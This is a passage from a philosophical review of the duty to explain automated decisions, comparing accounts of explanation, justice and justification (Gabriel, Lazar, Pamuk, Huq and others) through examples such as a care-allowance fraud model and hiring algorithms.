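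This supports general explanations much better than specific ones. The care authority could publish its model's purpose, test results and error rates, along with an argument for using it, and still not tell the parent why this claim scored 0.71. Gabriel cites Vredenburgh's right to explanation here, but that right depends on her own argument from self-advocacy. The authority would still have serious trouble meeting the publicity condition, since few citizens would be likely to accept a family's resemblance to past suspects as a ground for refusing a care allowance.

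Rawls's difference principle could favour an opaque model. It permits inequalities only if they do the most for the worst-off members of society. Gabriel takes this to mean that a system should make those people as well off as any alternative design would. Suppose an authority used AI to find poor families who had never claimed an allowance they were entitled to, and an opaque model found 900 of them while an interpretable one found 700. The difference principle seems to favour the opaque model, but the publicity condition counts against it. Gabriel expects some tensions between the principles, but he doesn't discuss this one.

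Gabriel is less sure about search engines and recommendation systems. They may influence what people believe and want profoundly enough to meet the second ground, but it's not clear that they affect background justice. He still thinks a technology with a large enough impact should be open to public justification even if it lies outside the basic structure, because citizens would otherwise leave too much of their future to private companies. He answers the objection that this leaves too little room for private experiments by arguing that people are freer when someone regulates the practices that could interfere with their freedom.

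### Lazar on power that the public can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, derives a similar requirement from an account of power. You have power over other people if you can shape their prospects, options or attitudes and they can't do the same to you. Power can do a lot of good, but it is always in some tension with individual freedom, social equality and a community's ability to govern itself. So besides making good decisions, the powerful must follow proper procedures, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to decide, which he calls authority.

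Lazar argues that nobody has legitimacy or authority unless the public can check that they do. Suppose a town's residents agree to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. She was properly selected, but she can't prove it, and neither you nor anyone nearby can check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

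This argument is convincing about secret appointments, but the official who signs the parent's letter was appointed publicly and only uses a model that nobody understands. To cover this kind of case, Lazar compares a community to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to prosper. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. In the same way, a community governs itself less if its officials act on outputs they can't explain. Lazar claims only a difference of degree, and the comparison supports that.

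On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community in whose name they act, though also to the people their decisions affect. Suppose the care authority used an improper procedure when it refused a child care at home, but the child doesn't need that care. Lazar thinks someone in the parent's position will often have no valid complaint, because the refusal was right. Everyone else can still complain that officials misused public power. This is rather harsh on the parent, because a parent who never learns how the authority reached its decision has no way of knowing that it was right.

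It follows that officials need not explain every decision, but must be able to explain any of them if asked. They can often explain the decision system as a whole, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

Lazar is unusually specific about what decision-makers should be able to explain. They must say which rules the system applies and what evidence it uses, since someone's browsing history probably shouldn't affect her credit. They must show that it treats like cases alike, which they can test by changing only a person's race and seeing whether the result changes. They must also show that its decisions are robust, meaning that a trivial change in the data wouldn't have reversed them and that the engineers didn't choose arbitrarily between models that work equally well. Suppose two fraud models each judge 94 percent of past claims correctly, but only one gives the parent a score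 above 0.60. The refusal then depends on which model an engineer happened to pick, and the parent couldn't learn this even from a perfectly faithful explanation of the model the authority used.

The public must also be able to trace each decision to someone with the authority to make it. Lazar's example is online copyright. Governments leave much of its enforcement to platforms, which avoid liability if they promptly remove pirated material. The platforms protect themselves by removing too much, and in effect rewrite the law without anyone's permission.

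### Objections to Lazar's account

Lazar applies this argument to companies to different degrees, distinguishing between acting in the public's name, as a government does, acting on its behalf, and acting merely by its leave. A platform that enforces copyright or hate speech law acts on the public's behalf, so it owes nearly as much explanation as a public agency would. An ordinary firm acts by the public's leave. It must be able to show that it has permission, but the demands of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. A bank that refuses a loan may therefore owe less explanation on Lazar's account than on Vredenburgh's, where the duty depends on how badly people need the loan.

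Lazar also argues that users' consent to a company's terms has little force if their only alternative is to give up most of digital life. Users can't consent for other people either, yet the data they share lets companies draw conclusions about people who never agreed to the terms.

Some explanations would help people cheat. Businesses that knew exactly how a search engine ranks pages could exploit the ranking. Lazar suggests giving such explanations to the public's representatives instead, as a military should explain its use of AI to its civilian overseers and not to the enemy. The care authority could use the same argument to keep its fraud model secret from claimants, and a parliamentary committee might then know much more about the refusal than the parent does.

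Lazar also argues that a good justification of the decision would not be enough, because it doesn't show how the authority decided or whether it had the right to. In response to the objection that people can't explain their own decisions either, he points out that officials can show what procedure they followed and what evidence they used without analysing their private motives.

The remaining objection is that accuracy matters more than explanations when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar agrees about medicine, where researchers can test a treatment in trials and patients can usually trust doctors to share their goals. He thinks these conditions are often missing when states and companies use AI to predict how people will behave.

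### Pamuk and the A-level grades

Pamuk (2025) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that Lazar asks for too little, because he mainly checks decisions against existing procedural standards. Her best example is from the Covid pandemic, when the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely decide who goes to which university. An algorithm predicted the grades from each school's past results, the ranking of its students and their earlier exam results. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most.

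Pamuk judges that the algorithm passed Lazar's tests, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex, age or religion. But when the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution of grades close to past averages, people could see which choices had disadvantaged state school students. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

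Pamuk calls this kind of explanation a system-level justification. The officials who buy and use a system explain publicly what they want it to achieve, how well its designers trained it for that purpose, and which groups gain or lose. The public then judges it by political standards, which people may dispute and which change over time.

Lazar has a fairly good reply. The algorithm could give equally able students different grades because of how earlier students at their schools had done, which looks like a failure to treat like cases alike. He also wants the value judgments behind a system on public record so people can object to them. But Pamuk is right that citizens have to decide for themselves whether a school's history is a fair basis for a grade, since an official could follow every procedure and still get that wrong.

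### Where the theories conflict

The table compares who can claim an explanation on each account, what it has to cover and who has to give it.

| Account | Who can claim it | What it covers | Who must give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Litigants, if it saves more than it costs | Likely errors in the case or the system | The court |
| Dworkinian | The litigant | What actually produced the output in this case | The court |
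| Dignitarian | The litigant | Reasons for relying on the output | The judge |
| Relational, as Metikoš and van Domselaar modify it | The litigant, with help if needed | What actually produced the output, in terms the litigant can use | The court |
| Gabriel | Citizens | The system's public rationale and performance | Developers and deployers |
| Lazar | The political community first, then decision-subjects | Rules, evidence, robustness and authorisation | Whoever governs, including some companies |
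| Pamuk | The public | Aims, design choices and effects on different groups | Officials, and sometimes designers |

The dignitarian account is closest to the duty to give reasons, since that duty requires a judge to state grounds that a litigant can answer. The duties that Gabriel, Lazar and Pamuk defend are more like an American agency's duty to publish its reasons for a new rule. So even if we based the duty to explain AI on justice rather than on the older legal duty, we would still have to choose between requiring something like a reasoned judgment and something like a public defence of a policy.

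An authority could give both, and Lazar regards his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's. But the two compete for the same staff and money, and one can undermine the other. Pamuk worries about counterfactual explanations. She imagines a child-protection system that lists what parents would have to change to keep their child, such as moving to a new home. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them, so the explanation would give the state more power over their private lives. This is a good reason to make officials defend the factors a system uses, but a weaker one for keeping parents ignorant of them, because the system has the same power over families who don't know what the factors are.

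The theories also disagree about whether to give up accuracy for an explanation. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) discusses how hospitals allocate donated livers. Most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die soon, using a score based on three blood measurements. Neural networks can match donors and recipients more accurately, so that each liver lasts longer, but they can't show how much each factor counted. Even if the designers leave out a patient's address and occupation, a combination of medical variables could stand in for them, and a patient who lost a place on the list because of this could not find out.

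The network is the better choice under theories concerned with outcomes, because it saves more years of life, while the score is better under theories concerned with procedure. Rueda and colleagues want designers to aim for what the economist Amartya Sen calls "comprehensive outcomes", which include how a result came about as well as the result. That is a sensible aim when a model can be both accurate and explainable, as some medical systems already are. When a model can't be both, a hospital still has to decide how many years of life an explanation is worth, which Sen's distinction doesn't settle.

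The care authority doesn't face this dilemma, because its model, however accurate, doesn't predict what the statute requires the authority to determine. Even someone who cares only about correct decisions has no reason to decide the claim by the model's score.

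## Treating AI as a new subject of justice

Gabriel, Lazar and Pamuk judge AI by ideas about justice and power that are older than machine learning. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, contrast this approach with one that treats AI as "the novel subject of a theory of justice". On this second view, AI changes society's structure so much that it raises its own questions of justice, as the tax system and the criminal courts do. Himmelreich and Lim leave the choice between the two approaches open.

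### Two claims in one phrase

People who call AI a new subject of justice may mean that AI systems are a new kind of thing that we can call just or unjust, alongside laws and markets. Or they may mean that AI wrongs people in ways that no existing principle condemns.

One can accept the first claim and reject the second. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin criticised Rawls for paying too little attention to families. Women usually did most of the housework and care, which limited their opportunities, and children first learned about justice at home. She concluded that principles of justice must apply to families too. Families were a new subject for those principles, but unequal opportunity was already a familiar complaint. Gabriel's extension of Rawls to AI is similar. Only the second claim would give the duty to explain AI a source that older theories lack.

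Matthew Le Bui and Safiya Umoja Noble seem to make the second claim in *We're Missing a Moral Framework of Justice in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They doubt that the fairness projects that companies and universities fund can solve the problems that prompted them, and point to community organisations that campaign against facial recognition and other predictive technologies. This is a good criticism of engineers who adjust a model until its statistics look equal. A facial recognition system could identify everyone equally well and still help the police follow people who have done nothing wrong.

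But the criticism may only show that engineers have ignored theories of justice. As *Justice, injustice, and artificial intelligence* (2022) points out, philosophers and political theorists already have detailed frameworks for disputes about what justice requires. To support the second claim, we would need to find a wrong that those frameworks do not cover.

### Predictions that work worse for some groups

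In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a prediction can be unjust regardless of what anyone does with it. They propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for advantaged ones.

Suppose the care authority scraps its fraud model and commissions one that predicts whether a child needs care at home, which is the statutory test. The authority tests the new model on 9,000 old claims that doctors have since checked. Of these, 1,000 come from a minority community that has long had poor access to specialists, so its children have thinner medical records. The engineers can build three versions.

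| Version | Errors in 8,000 majority claims | Errors in 1,000 minority claims | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 (5%) | 150 (15%) | 550 |
| B | 480 (6%) | 90 (9%) | 570 |
| C | 960 (12%) | 80 (8%) | 1,040 |

An engineer who wanted the fewest errors would choose A. On Lazar and Stone's principle, A is unjust because switching to B would cut the minority's error rate by 6 percentage points and raise the majority's by only 1. B is acceptable if C is the only other option, since switching from B to C would cut the minority's error rate by only 1 point and raise the majority's by 6. But the principle doesn't specify how large a gain for the minority justifies a given loss for the majority, so people could reasonably disagree about a version that cut the minority's error rate by 4 points and raised the majority's by 3.

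When a model performs worse for some groups, the injustice is more serious if the gap results from past injustice than if it is a statistical accident. Exam invigilation software, for instance, works worse for people with darker skin partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as the norm. It is also worse for a state or a large company to endorse such a model than for a small contractor.

Lazar and Stone give two main reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions. First, an authority wants to cite a prediction to justify its decision, which would be circular if we could judge the prediction only by the decisions it leads to. Second, engineers who adjusted predictions to produce what they considered a just society would bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone would have engineers test a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold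 to whoever has the authority to make it.

It is less clear that a gap wrongs anyone if nobody acts on it. Suppose officials rechecked every minority claim by hand and corrected all 150 of version A's errors. The community could still complain that the authority had built a tool around other people's children, but this seems a much milder complaint than one about a wrongly refused allowance.

If the gap in error rates is a wrong, no letter to a single parent could reveal it. The letter might accurately describe how version A processed the claim, and the claim might be one of the 850 from the minority community that the model got right. To discover the injustice, somebody has to compare the rates between groups, find out why they differ, and know which other versions the engineers could have built. The whole community would have an interest in that explanation, including families who have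 never applied.

### One arbitrary system across a whole sector

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, look for the wrong in how widely people use a system. They first claim that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone, though many rejected applicants would disagree. Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. This is arbitrary because it is a bad way to find the good employee she wants. But she would wrong the other applicants only if she owed it to *them* to pursue her own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why she would owe them that.

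There are exceptions. It would be wrong for the decision-maker to reject people because of their race, even if race predicted what she was looking for, and she may also wrong applicants by departing from criteria she has announced. Creel and Hellman restrict the argument to decisions that have no specific criteria laid down, so the care authority, which has a statutory test, can't use it as a defence.

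They think the situation changes when the same arbitrary method spreads across a sector. By 2021, more than a third of Fortune 100 companies were using HireVue to screen candidates. Different models can also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. Machine learning often picks up accidental patterns. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which a portable scanner stamped on its images. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a widely used set of hiring data all happened to be terrible employees. Many employers' models might then reject Williams graduates, leaving them almost nowhere else to apply, even if every model passed the standard tests of fairness between groups.

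Their remedy is to add randomness. In one example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them are well qualified. One model finds all the qualified people except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice, so the two are equally accurate. If ten employers use the first model, Juan gets no interviews. If each employer instead tosses a coin to choose between the models, the chance that all ten reject Juan is 1 in 1,024, and no employer's shortlist is less accurate.

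Juan could receive ten letters truthfully explaining the decisions and still not learn what had happened to him, because the ten decisions were not independent. He would need to know which employers share a model and where its training data came from. An individual employer might not know this either, so somebody would have to explain how the whole sector hires.

But as Creel and Hellman point out, randomising would help Juan even if nobody could work out why the first model had rejected him. Systemic exclusion therefore gives a government a strong reason to make employers vary their models, but a weaker one to make anybody explain them.

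### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no good basis for a general right to have a human make the state's decisions. Some people want this new right, and the asymmetry thesis might seem to support it. Huq rejects four possible grounds for it: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act in a reasoned and individual way, and wider social effects.

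Huq's hardest case is that of Catherine Taylor, the woman whose background check included someone else's drug charge. She was also refused federal housing assistance after an automated check, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support human review strongly, but Huq replies that we should count all the errors a system makes, including those that reviewers add. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong. If reviewers correct 100 of these errors but also reverse 150 correct decisions, 550 claims end up wrong.

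Huq cites evidence that this happens. Studies found that probation officers predicted reoffending less accurately when they overrode a statistical tool. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also expects appeals to come disproportionately from people with money and education, whether or not their appeals have merit. If a model lacks the information that people bring to appeals, he would rather improve its data than correct its mistakes one person at a time.

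He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the state could not use flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. It should not use a model where there is nothing suitable to predict, which he notes is an objection critics make to models that evaluate teachers. So the right might have protected Sarah Wysocki better than an explanation of her score.

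To show that it had respected this right, an authority would have to explain its data, tests and audit results, but not why it refused the parent's claim. Huq argues that the designers' reasons are already built into the model and protect against arbitrary treatment just as well as reasons given afterwards. But the designers settled on those reasons without seeing the specialist's report on this child.

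Huq also argues that a mistake does not by itself wrong anyone, since criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting innocent people. But those courts also let a convicted person appeal, and she needs to know the case against her to do so. Giving someone reasons also does not require letting an official override the model. The parent could use the reasons to report an error, and engineers could then look for it in other claims. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults in a system.

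### How much of this is new

Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice may already cover most of these wrongs. It is about social processes that put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Young's example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. Her prospective landlord then requires three months' rent in advance, and she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have obeyed the law and treated her decently.

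In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) quote Le Bui and Noble's complaint and offer Young's theory as the missing framework. The theory even covers people for whom nobody has built a model. Engineers tend to work on problems for which there is money and data. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people.

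Himmelreich and Lim apply the theory to an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers treated medical spending as a measure of need. The algorithm predicted spending equally well for Black and white patients, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm selected Black patients less often. If two equally sick people cost $10,000 and $7,000 a year, a model can predict both figures perfectly and still rank the second person as less needy. Possible reasons for the lower spending include doctors' assumptions, the distance to clinics and patients' distrust.

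Lazar and Stone face this difficulty too. The algorithm performed equally well for both groups at the task its designers set. Lazar and Stone can criticise its performance only by measuring it against need, so we first have to decide what the model should predict.

A list of how much each input contributed would not reveal the problem either. It might show that last year's low costs lowered a patient's score, but not why the costs were low. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, think that some outputs need a "socio-structural" explanation, which describes the social arrangements behind the data. They borrow an example about a teacher who decides beforehand to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A, but her exam doesn't fully explain her grade. Other students could have done the same and still got Bs, so a full explanation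 has to mention the teacher's limit of one A.

Such explanations can also show whether we should repair a model or change something else. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) discusses an algorithm that Austria's employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. Only people with a chance between 25 and 66 percent were to get the service's support. The model lowered the estimate for women, non-European citizens and people with care responsibilities. If caring for a disabled child lowered a mother's estimate from 30 to 24 percent, she would lose the support.

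The estimate might be quite accurate, because employers hire such women less often. In that case we learn about the labour market from the explanation, and adjusting the model would not change how employers behave. The service could still decide to help people with low chances. Fahimi and colleagues take their account of justice from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who developed it in the 1990s, so this kind of explanation doesn't depend on new principles.

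Juan's case is much like Sandy's, since each employer may act permissibly and he still ends up without work. The one difference is that Young wrote about large groups, whereas Juan may be the only person the models reject, or may have nothing in common with the others they reject. But to explain why his exclusion matters, Creel and Hellman use existing theories of opportunity, freedom and equality, including those of Rawls and Sen. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) likewise connects systemic exclusion to "patterned inequality", in which one disadvantage leads to another.

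Predictive justice has a better claim to be a new principle. However, Lazar and Stone apply it to every kind of prediction, and say that censuses and medical research also tend to work better for people who are better off. So if they have found a new subject of justice, it is prediction rather than AI. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that where EU discrimination law applies, a model's worse performance for a protected group could already count as discrimination.

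Large-scale error isn't new either. The Australian formula that averaged people's incomes produced false debts across the country without any machine learning. Bureaucracies deliberately apply one rule to everyone to protect people from the whims of individual officials, so a bad rule harms everyone it covers. It may be new, however, that competing firms can end up using much the same rule without knowing it.

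Other writers derive demands on whole systems from traditional principles. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the requirement to treat like cases alike, and argue that in an unjust society an algorithm alone can't identify like cases well enough. Renée Jorgensen starts from the rule of law, and concludes that citizens must be able to anticipate which facts the police will use to predict crime, so that they can keep those facts from applying to them. A family that knew the care authority counted late forms as a sign of fraud could at least try to file on time.

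Existing principles of justice may still have gaps. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that track crime patterns and distribute their harms unevenly, and argues that no prevailing theory of algorithmic fairness, including predictive justice, fully explains why they seem morally different. But a case that current theories can't fully explain may only need a better application of an older idea. So far, the argument for judging AI by existing principles of justice is much stronger than the argument that it needs new ones.

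### The cost of starting again

Someone who bases a demand for explanation on new principles gives up a great deal of settled law. Courts have spent decades working out what a statement of reasons must contain and what happens when an authority fails to give one. There is no comparable case law on predictive justice or systemic exclusion, so a court would have to decide how large a gap in error rates is unjust, who may complain about it and what counts as explaining it.

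Treating AI as a new subject of justice would also require deciding who owes the explanation. Lazar and Stone assign particular responsibility for predictive justice to the people who design and deploy models. Lin and Chen think that everyone who takes part in the unjust structure shares responsibility for reforming it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) proposes making model providers, and sometimes decision-makers, liable for inaccurate classifications. The groups harmed by these errors are often large and poor, so they struggle to organise a challenge.

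Himmelreich and Lim try to separate responsibility from blame. If you spill water on my laptop by accident, you aren't to blame, but you should still pay for the repair. Similarly, an employer might have to help correct an exclusion it didn't intend. This works well for the laptop because we know who spilled the water. The parent, too, at least knows which authority signed the letter. But ten employers, a software company and whoever compiled the data could each tell Juan to ask one of the others.

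Principles designed for a technology may also become outdated with it. In 2020, Huq limited machine decisions to high-volume predictions with plenty of historical data, and thought that machines would not be able to handle ethical or other normative questions in the foreseeable future. Nevada's plan to have a language model draft rulings on disputed benefit claims already goes well beyond those limits. Lazar and Stone's principle is more general, but we need right answers to count errors before we can apply it. When a language model drafts an authority's letters, there may be no single error rate to compare. Engineers would first have to agree on what makes one letter worse than another, and then check whether one community was getting more of the worse letters.

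## Whether justification or accuracy can take the place of explanation

Some philosophers think that people who demand explanations are asking for the wrong thing. They see little point in finding out how a model reached a decision if the authority using it is nearly always correct, or can show that the particular decision was correct. One test of these arguments is whether they would also excuse judges and officials from giving reasons. A philosopher whose argument would do so must either accept that result or explain why software is different.

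### Superfluous, impossible or a poor means

In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg distinguish several things people might mean by a right to an explanation. It could be a right to an explanation of one bureaucratic decision, to an explanation based on grounds that citizens with different values could share, or to a general account of a whole automated system. They argue that such a right is either superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

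A right to explanation could be superfluous where people already have an equally good protection. In Denmark, for instance, the authority owes the parent reasons whether or not it used a model. This objection doesn't undermine the older duty to give reasons, because it depends on that duty to protect the parent. But it doesn't apply to a bank in a country where lenders don't have to give anyone reasons.

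An authority that can't explain its model is still responsible for choosing it, so the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible doesn't excuse it. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, said that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain their decisions. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, lenders still have a statutory duty to give specific reasons. A lender that can't give them with one model has to use another. Similarly, an official who must give reasons can't excuse himself by saying that he decided on instinct and can't put his grounds into words. He has to find grounds he can state, or decide differently.

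Edwards and Veale (2018) had already argued in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that explanations serve their purposes poorly, and warned of a "transparency fallacy". They noted that individual rights in privacy law had placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They wanted to keep those rights but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

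Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision is unjustified. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

The rarity of errors is a weak argument against requiring explanations because nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong. Suppose an authority refuses 2,000 families an allowance each year, and 40 of the refusals are wrong. An auditor who checks a random 200 refusals will find about four mistakes and conclude that the error rate is around 2 percent. The other 36 or so families still have no allowance and no way of telling that they were wrongly refused. With usable explanations, at least some of them could find the mistakes themselves.

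Most court judgments are presumably right too, and the wrong ones are scattered, but few people would conclude that judges should stop giving reasons. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that writing reasons is a fairly light burden for a judge, whereas making an opaque model explainable may be a very heavy one. That difference is real, but the burden varies from system to system and has nothing to do with how rare the mistakes are.

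Their last complaint is that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. When a central bank uses an economic model to decide to raise interest rates, a family may lose its home, and the bank doesn't explain the decision to that family. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks automation by itself creates the right. But there is a reason to treat a refused allowance differently from a rise in interest rates, whether a person or a machine decides, because the refusal depends on facts about one child. The parent may know those facts better than the authority does and could correct mistakes about them.

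### Judging systems by their outcomes

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor begins by saying that people want explanations so they can check that decisions are fair, keep control of their own lives and notice wider social harm. To serve these purposes, an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for the person asking.

Suppose a lender refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The lender may be right about her history, but that doesn't settle whether it treated her fairly. Loan history might matter because it is evidence of responsible borrowing, or only because it tends to go with being rich. To find out which, she needs to know the lender's reason for using it.

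Taylor doubts that people can usually get explanations like this. Computer scientists still disagree about whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in a complex system, and a model has no reasons of its own to give. Providing these explanations would also require much closer scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced, so whole industries would have to change how they work.

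The point about scrutiny doesn't apply to judges and many officials. They have had to explain themselves for decades, so a right to explanation would be much less disruptive for them.

Taylor could consistently keep the duty to give reasons for judges because judges, unlike clouds, have reasons. But the parent is asking the authority, and the people who run it had some reason for buying a fraud model and refusing every claim scoring above 0.60. Taylor replies that organisations often hide such reasons too. However, a court can order disclosure, and Taylor accepts that we could reasonably ask for reasons from a company that became more open.

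Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on the hostility women face rather than what misogynists feel.

This approach is good at exposing patterns. An audit might show that the care authority refuses eligible families twice as often if they have moved house, which would be enough to condemn the model. But the approach does much less for the 36 families whose wrong refusals the auditor missed, because good results on average don't correct a particular mistake. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy.

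If good outcomes were enough, a court that decided 98 percent of its cases correctly could stop giving reasons for its judgments. Taylor can reply that a judge, unlike a model, can answer a request for reasons, but the person who lost needs an answer just as much whether a judge or a model made the decision.

### Showing that the decision was right

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, propose replacing explanations with justifications. They think post hoc explanations are supposed to reveal the motivating reason for a decision but can't.

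A popular method called LIME fits a simple linear model around a single decision. That model may be accurate only near that decision, so the factors LIME identifies for one rejected applicant may not apply to the next. If people later discover that an explanation was unreliable, they may trust the system even less than before.

Babic and colleagues also deny that trust depends on understanding. Doctors still don't fully know how paracetamol works, but people trust it because of the trials and institutions behind it. Conversely, people can distrust a system that everyone could understand. Nobody would trust a simple and otherwise fair system for allocating organs if they knew it cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

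They give the example of Tom, who asks why a system has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would be a moral argument about how the system ranks patients. It would consider how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how many good years of life it would bring, and whether race or religion had affected the ranking.

Such an argument can fail. Suppose the first 50 places go to white patients in poor health, aged 51 to 60, and the last 50 to Black patients in good health, aged 21 to 30. If Tom is one of the Black patients, at number 57, it is hard to see what could justify his place. Babic and colleagues want people to make these arguments because they doubt that machines should choose between competing values.

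Robbins argues that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we don't need machine learning, because ordinary automation can apply them. Babic and colleagues answer that we may know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each one. For example, a law school might decide to consider only college grades and an admissions test, and use a model to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

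Under their view, judges would still give reasons, because they take judges as their model. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, it considers whether the stated reasons are sound, without investigating whether the judge, who may be a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police.

But the appeals court reviews reasons that the trial judge gave. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) notes that appeals courts look for errors of law, or errors in how the judge applied the law to the facts disclosed in the reasons, and that a failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. Babic and colleagues would also accept a justification worked out after the decision, but the Supreme Court refused to accept one in *State Farm*.

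Babic and colleagues make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe. They treat the case as extreme, but it shows that an improper ground can spoil a decision even if someone later finds a good argument for it. People therefore need a way to discover improper grounds, and a justification that played no part in the decision can't reveal them.

### A second system that argues for the first

Some defenders of justifiability would automate the justification. An opaque system would make a recommendation, and a second system, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, would generate an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not describe how the first system reached its output.

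They illustrate this with Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but the side effects would spoil his enjoyment of food, and in his culture sharing meals is a large part of what makes life worth living. The first system recommends palliative care partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with these preferences. If his doctor learns only that ethnicity affected the output, Dave might reject good advice. If the second system's output includes the effect of chemotherapy on his enjoyment of meals, Dave and his doctor can both see why the advice suits him.

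On this view, justifications are also more useful in appeals. An appeal should succeed only if the decision was wrong, which depends on the facts and the proper standards, not on the model's calculations. A wrong recommendation should be easier to spot, because the second system would have to support it with a false claim or a bad inference.

The argument works well for Dave because he still has a choice. If he and his doctor accept the second system's argument and act on it, they adopt its reasons as their own. The parent has no such choice, because the authority has already refused the claim.

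Another of their examples supports their case less well. Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The first system refuses him, and the second gives the reason that his score is below 720. But the bank typically refuses similar white applicants only if their scores are below 660. A cautious bank might reasonably require 720 from everyone, and one that accepts more risk might require 660, so the justification for each decision seems acceptable on its own.

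Defenders of justifiability agree that this is unfair. Their remedy is to compare the justifications in regular audits, and they are right that a bank would need these even if it could explain its model. But if an engineer reran Sam's application with only his race changed, she might find that the bank would have approved the loan. That counterfactual explanation would give Sam strong evidence of discrimination, whereas the justification he received would conceal it.

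They also argue that a lender can be procedurally fair even if its model uses race, provided that race helps to predict repayment and the lender treats people who are equally likely to repay the same way. They accept that the outcome may still be unjust. American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, so an applicant there has good reason to want to know what the model used.

A justification can also fail to reveal simple mistakes. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) reports that in Houston, the court said teachers had to be able to replicate their scores. A good argument for dismissing ineffective teachers would not have revealed a data-entry error.

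Courts seldom look behind an official's stated reasons, as supporters of automated justifications can fairly point out. But this is partly because it's very hard to find out what an official was really thinking, whereas engineers can rerun a model with one fact changed. If we accept justifications alone from people partly because we can't get anything better, that doesn't support accepting them alone for models when we can.

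Some writers want both justification and explanation. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. *An uninterpretable right* (2025) similarly concludes that counterfactual explanations may help auditors but don't show that a decision is legitimate. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person who acts on a system's recommendation needs an explanation of it to be properly responsible for her decision.

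This combination suits the care-allowance case. The parent needs a justification under the statute, and anyone reviewing the letter needs a causal explanation to check it against.

### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. They say an explanation can help people stand up for themselves only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria instead of setting them in advance.

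Suppose a museum panel is choosing a new director. If the panel has to defend its choice with facts that the rejected candidates can check, it will tend to rely on years of experience and money raised. It may then pass over someone whose ideas would have transformed the museum, because it can't prove the promise it sees in them.

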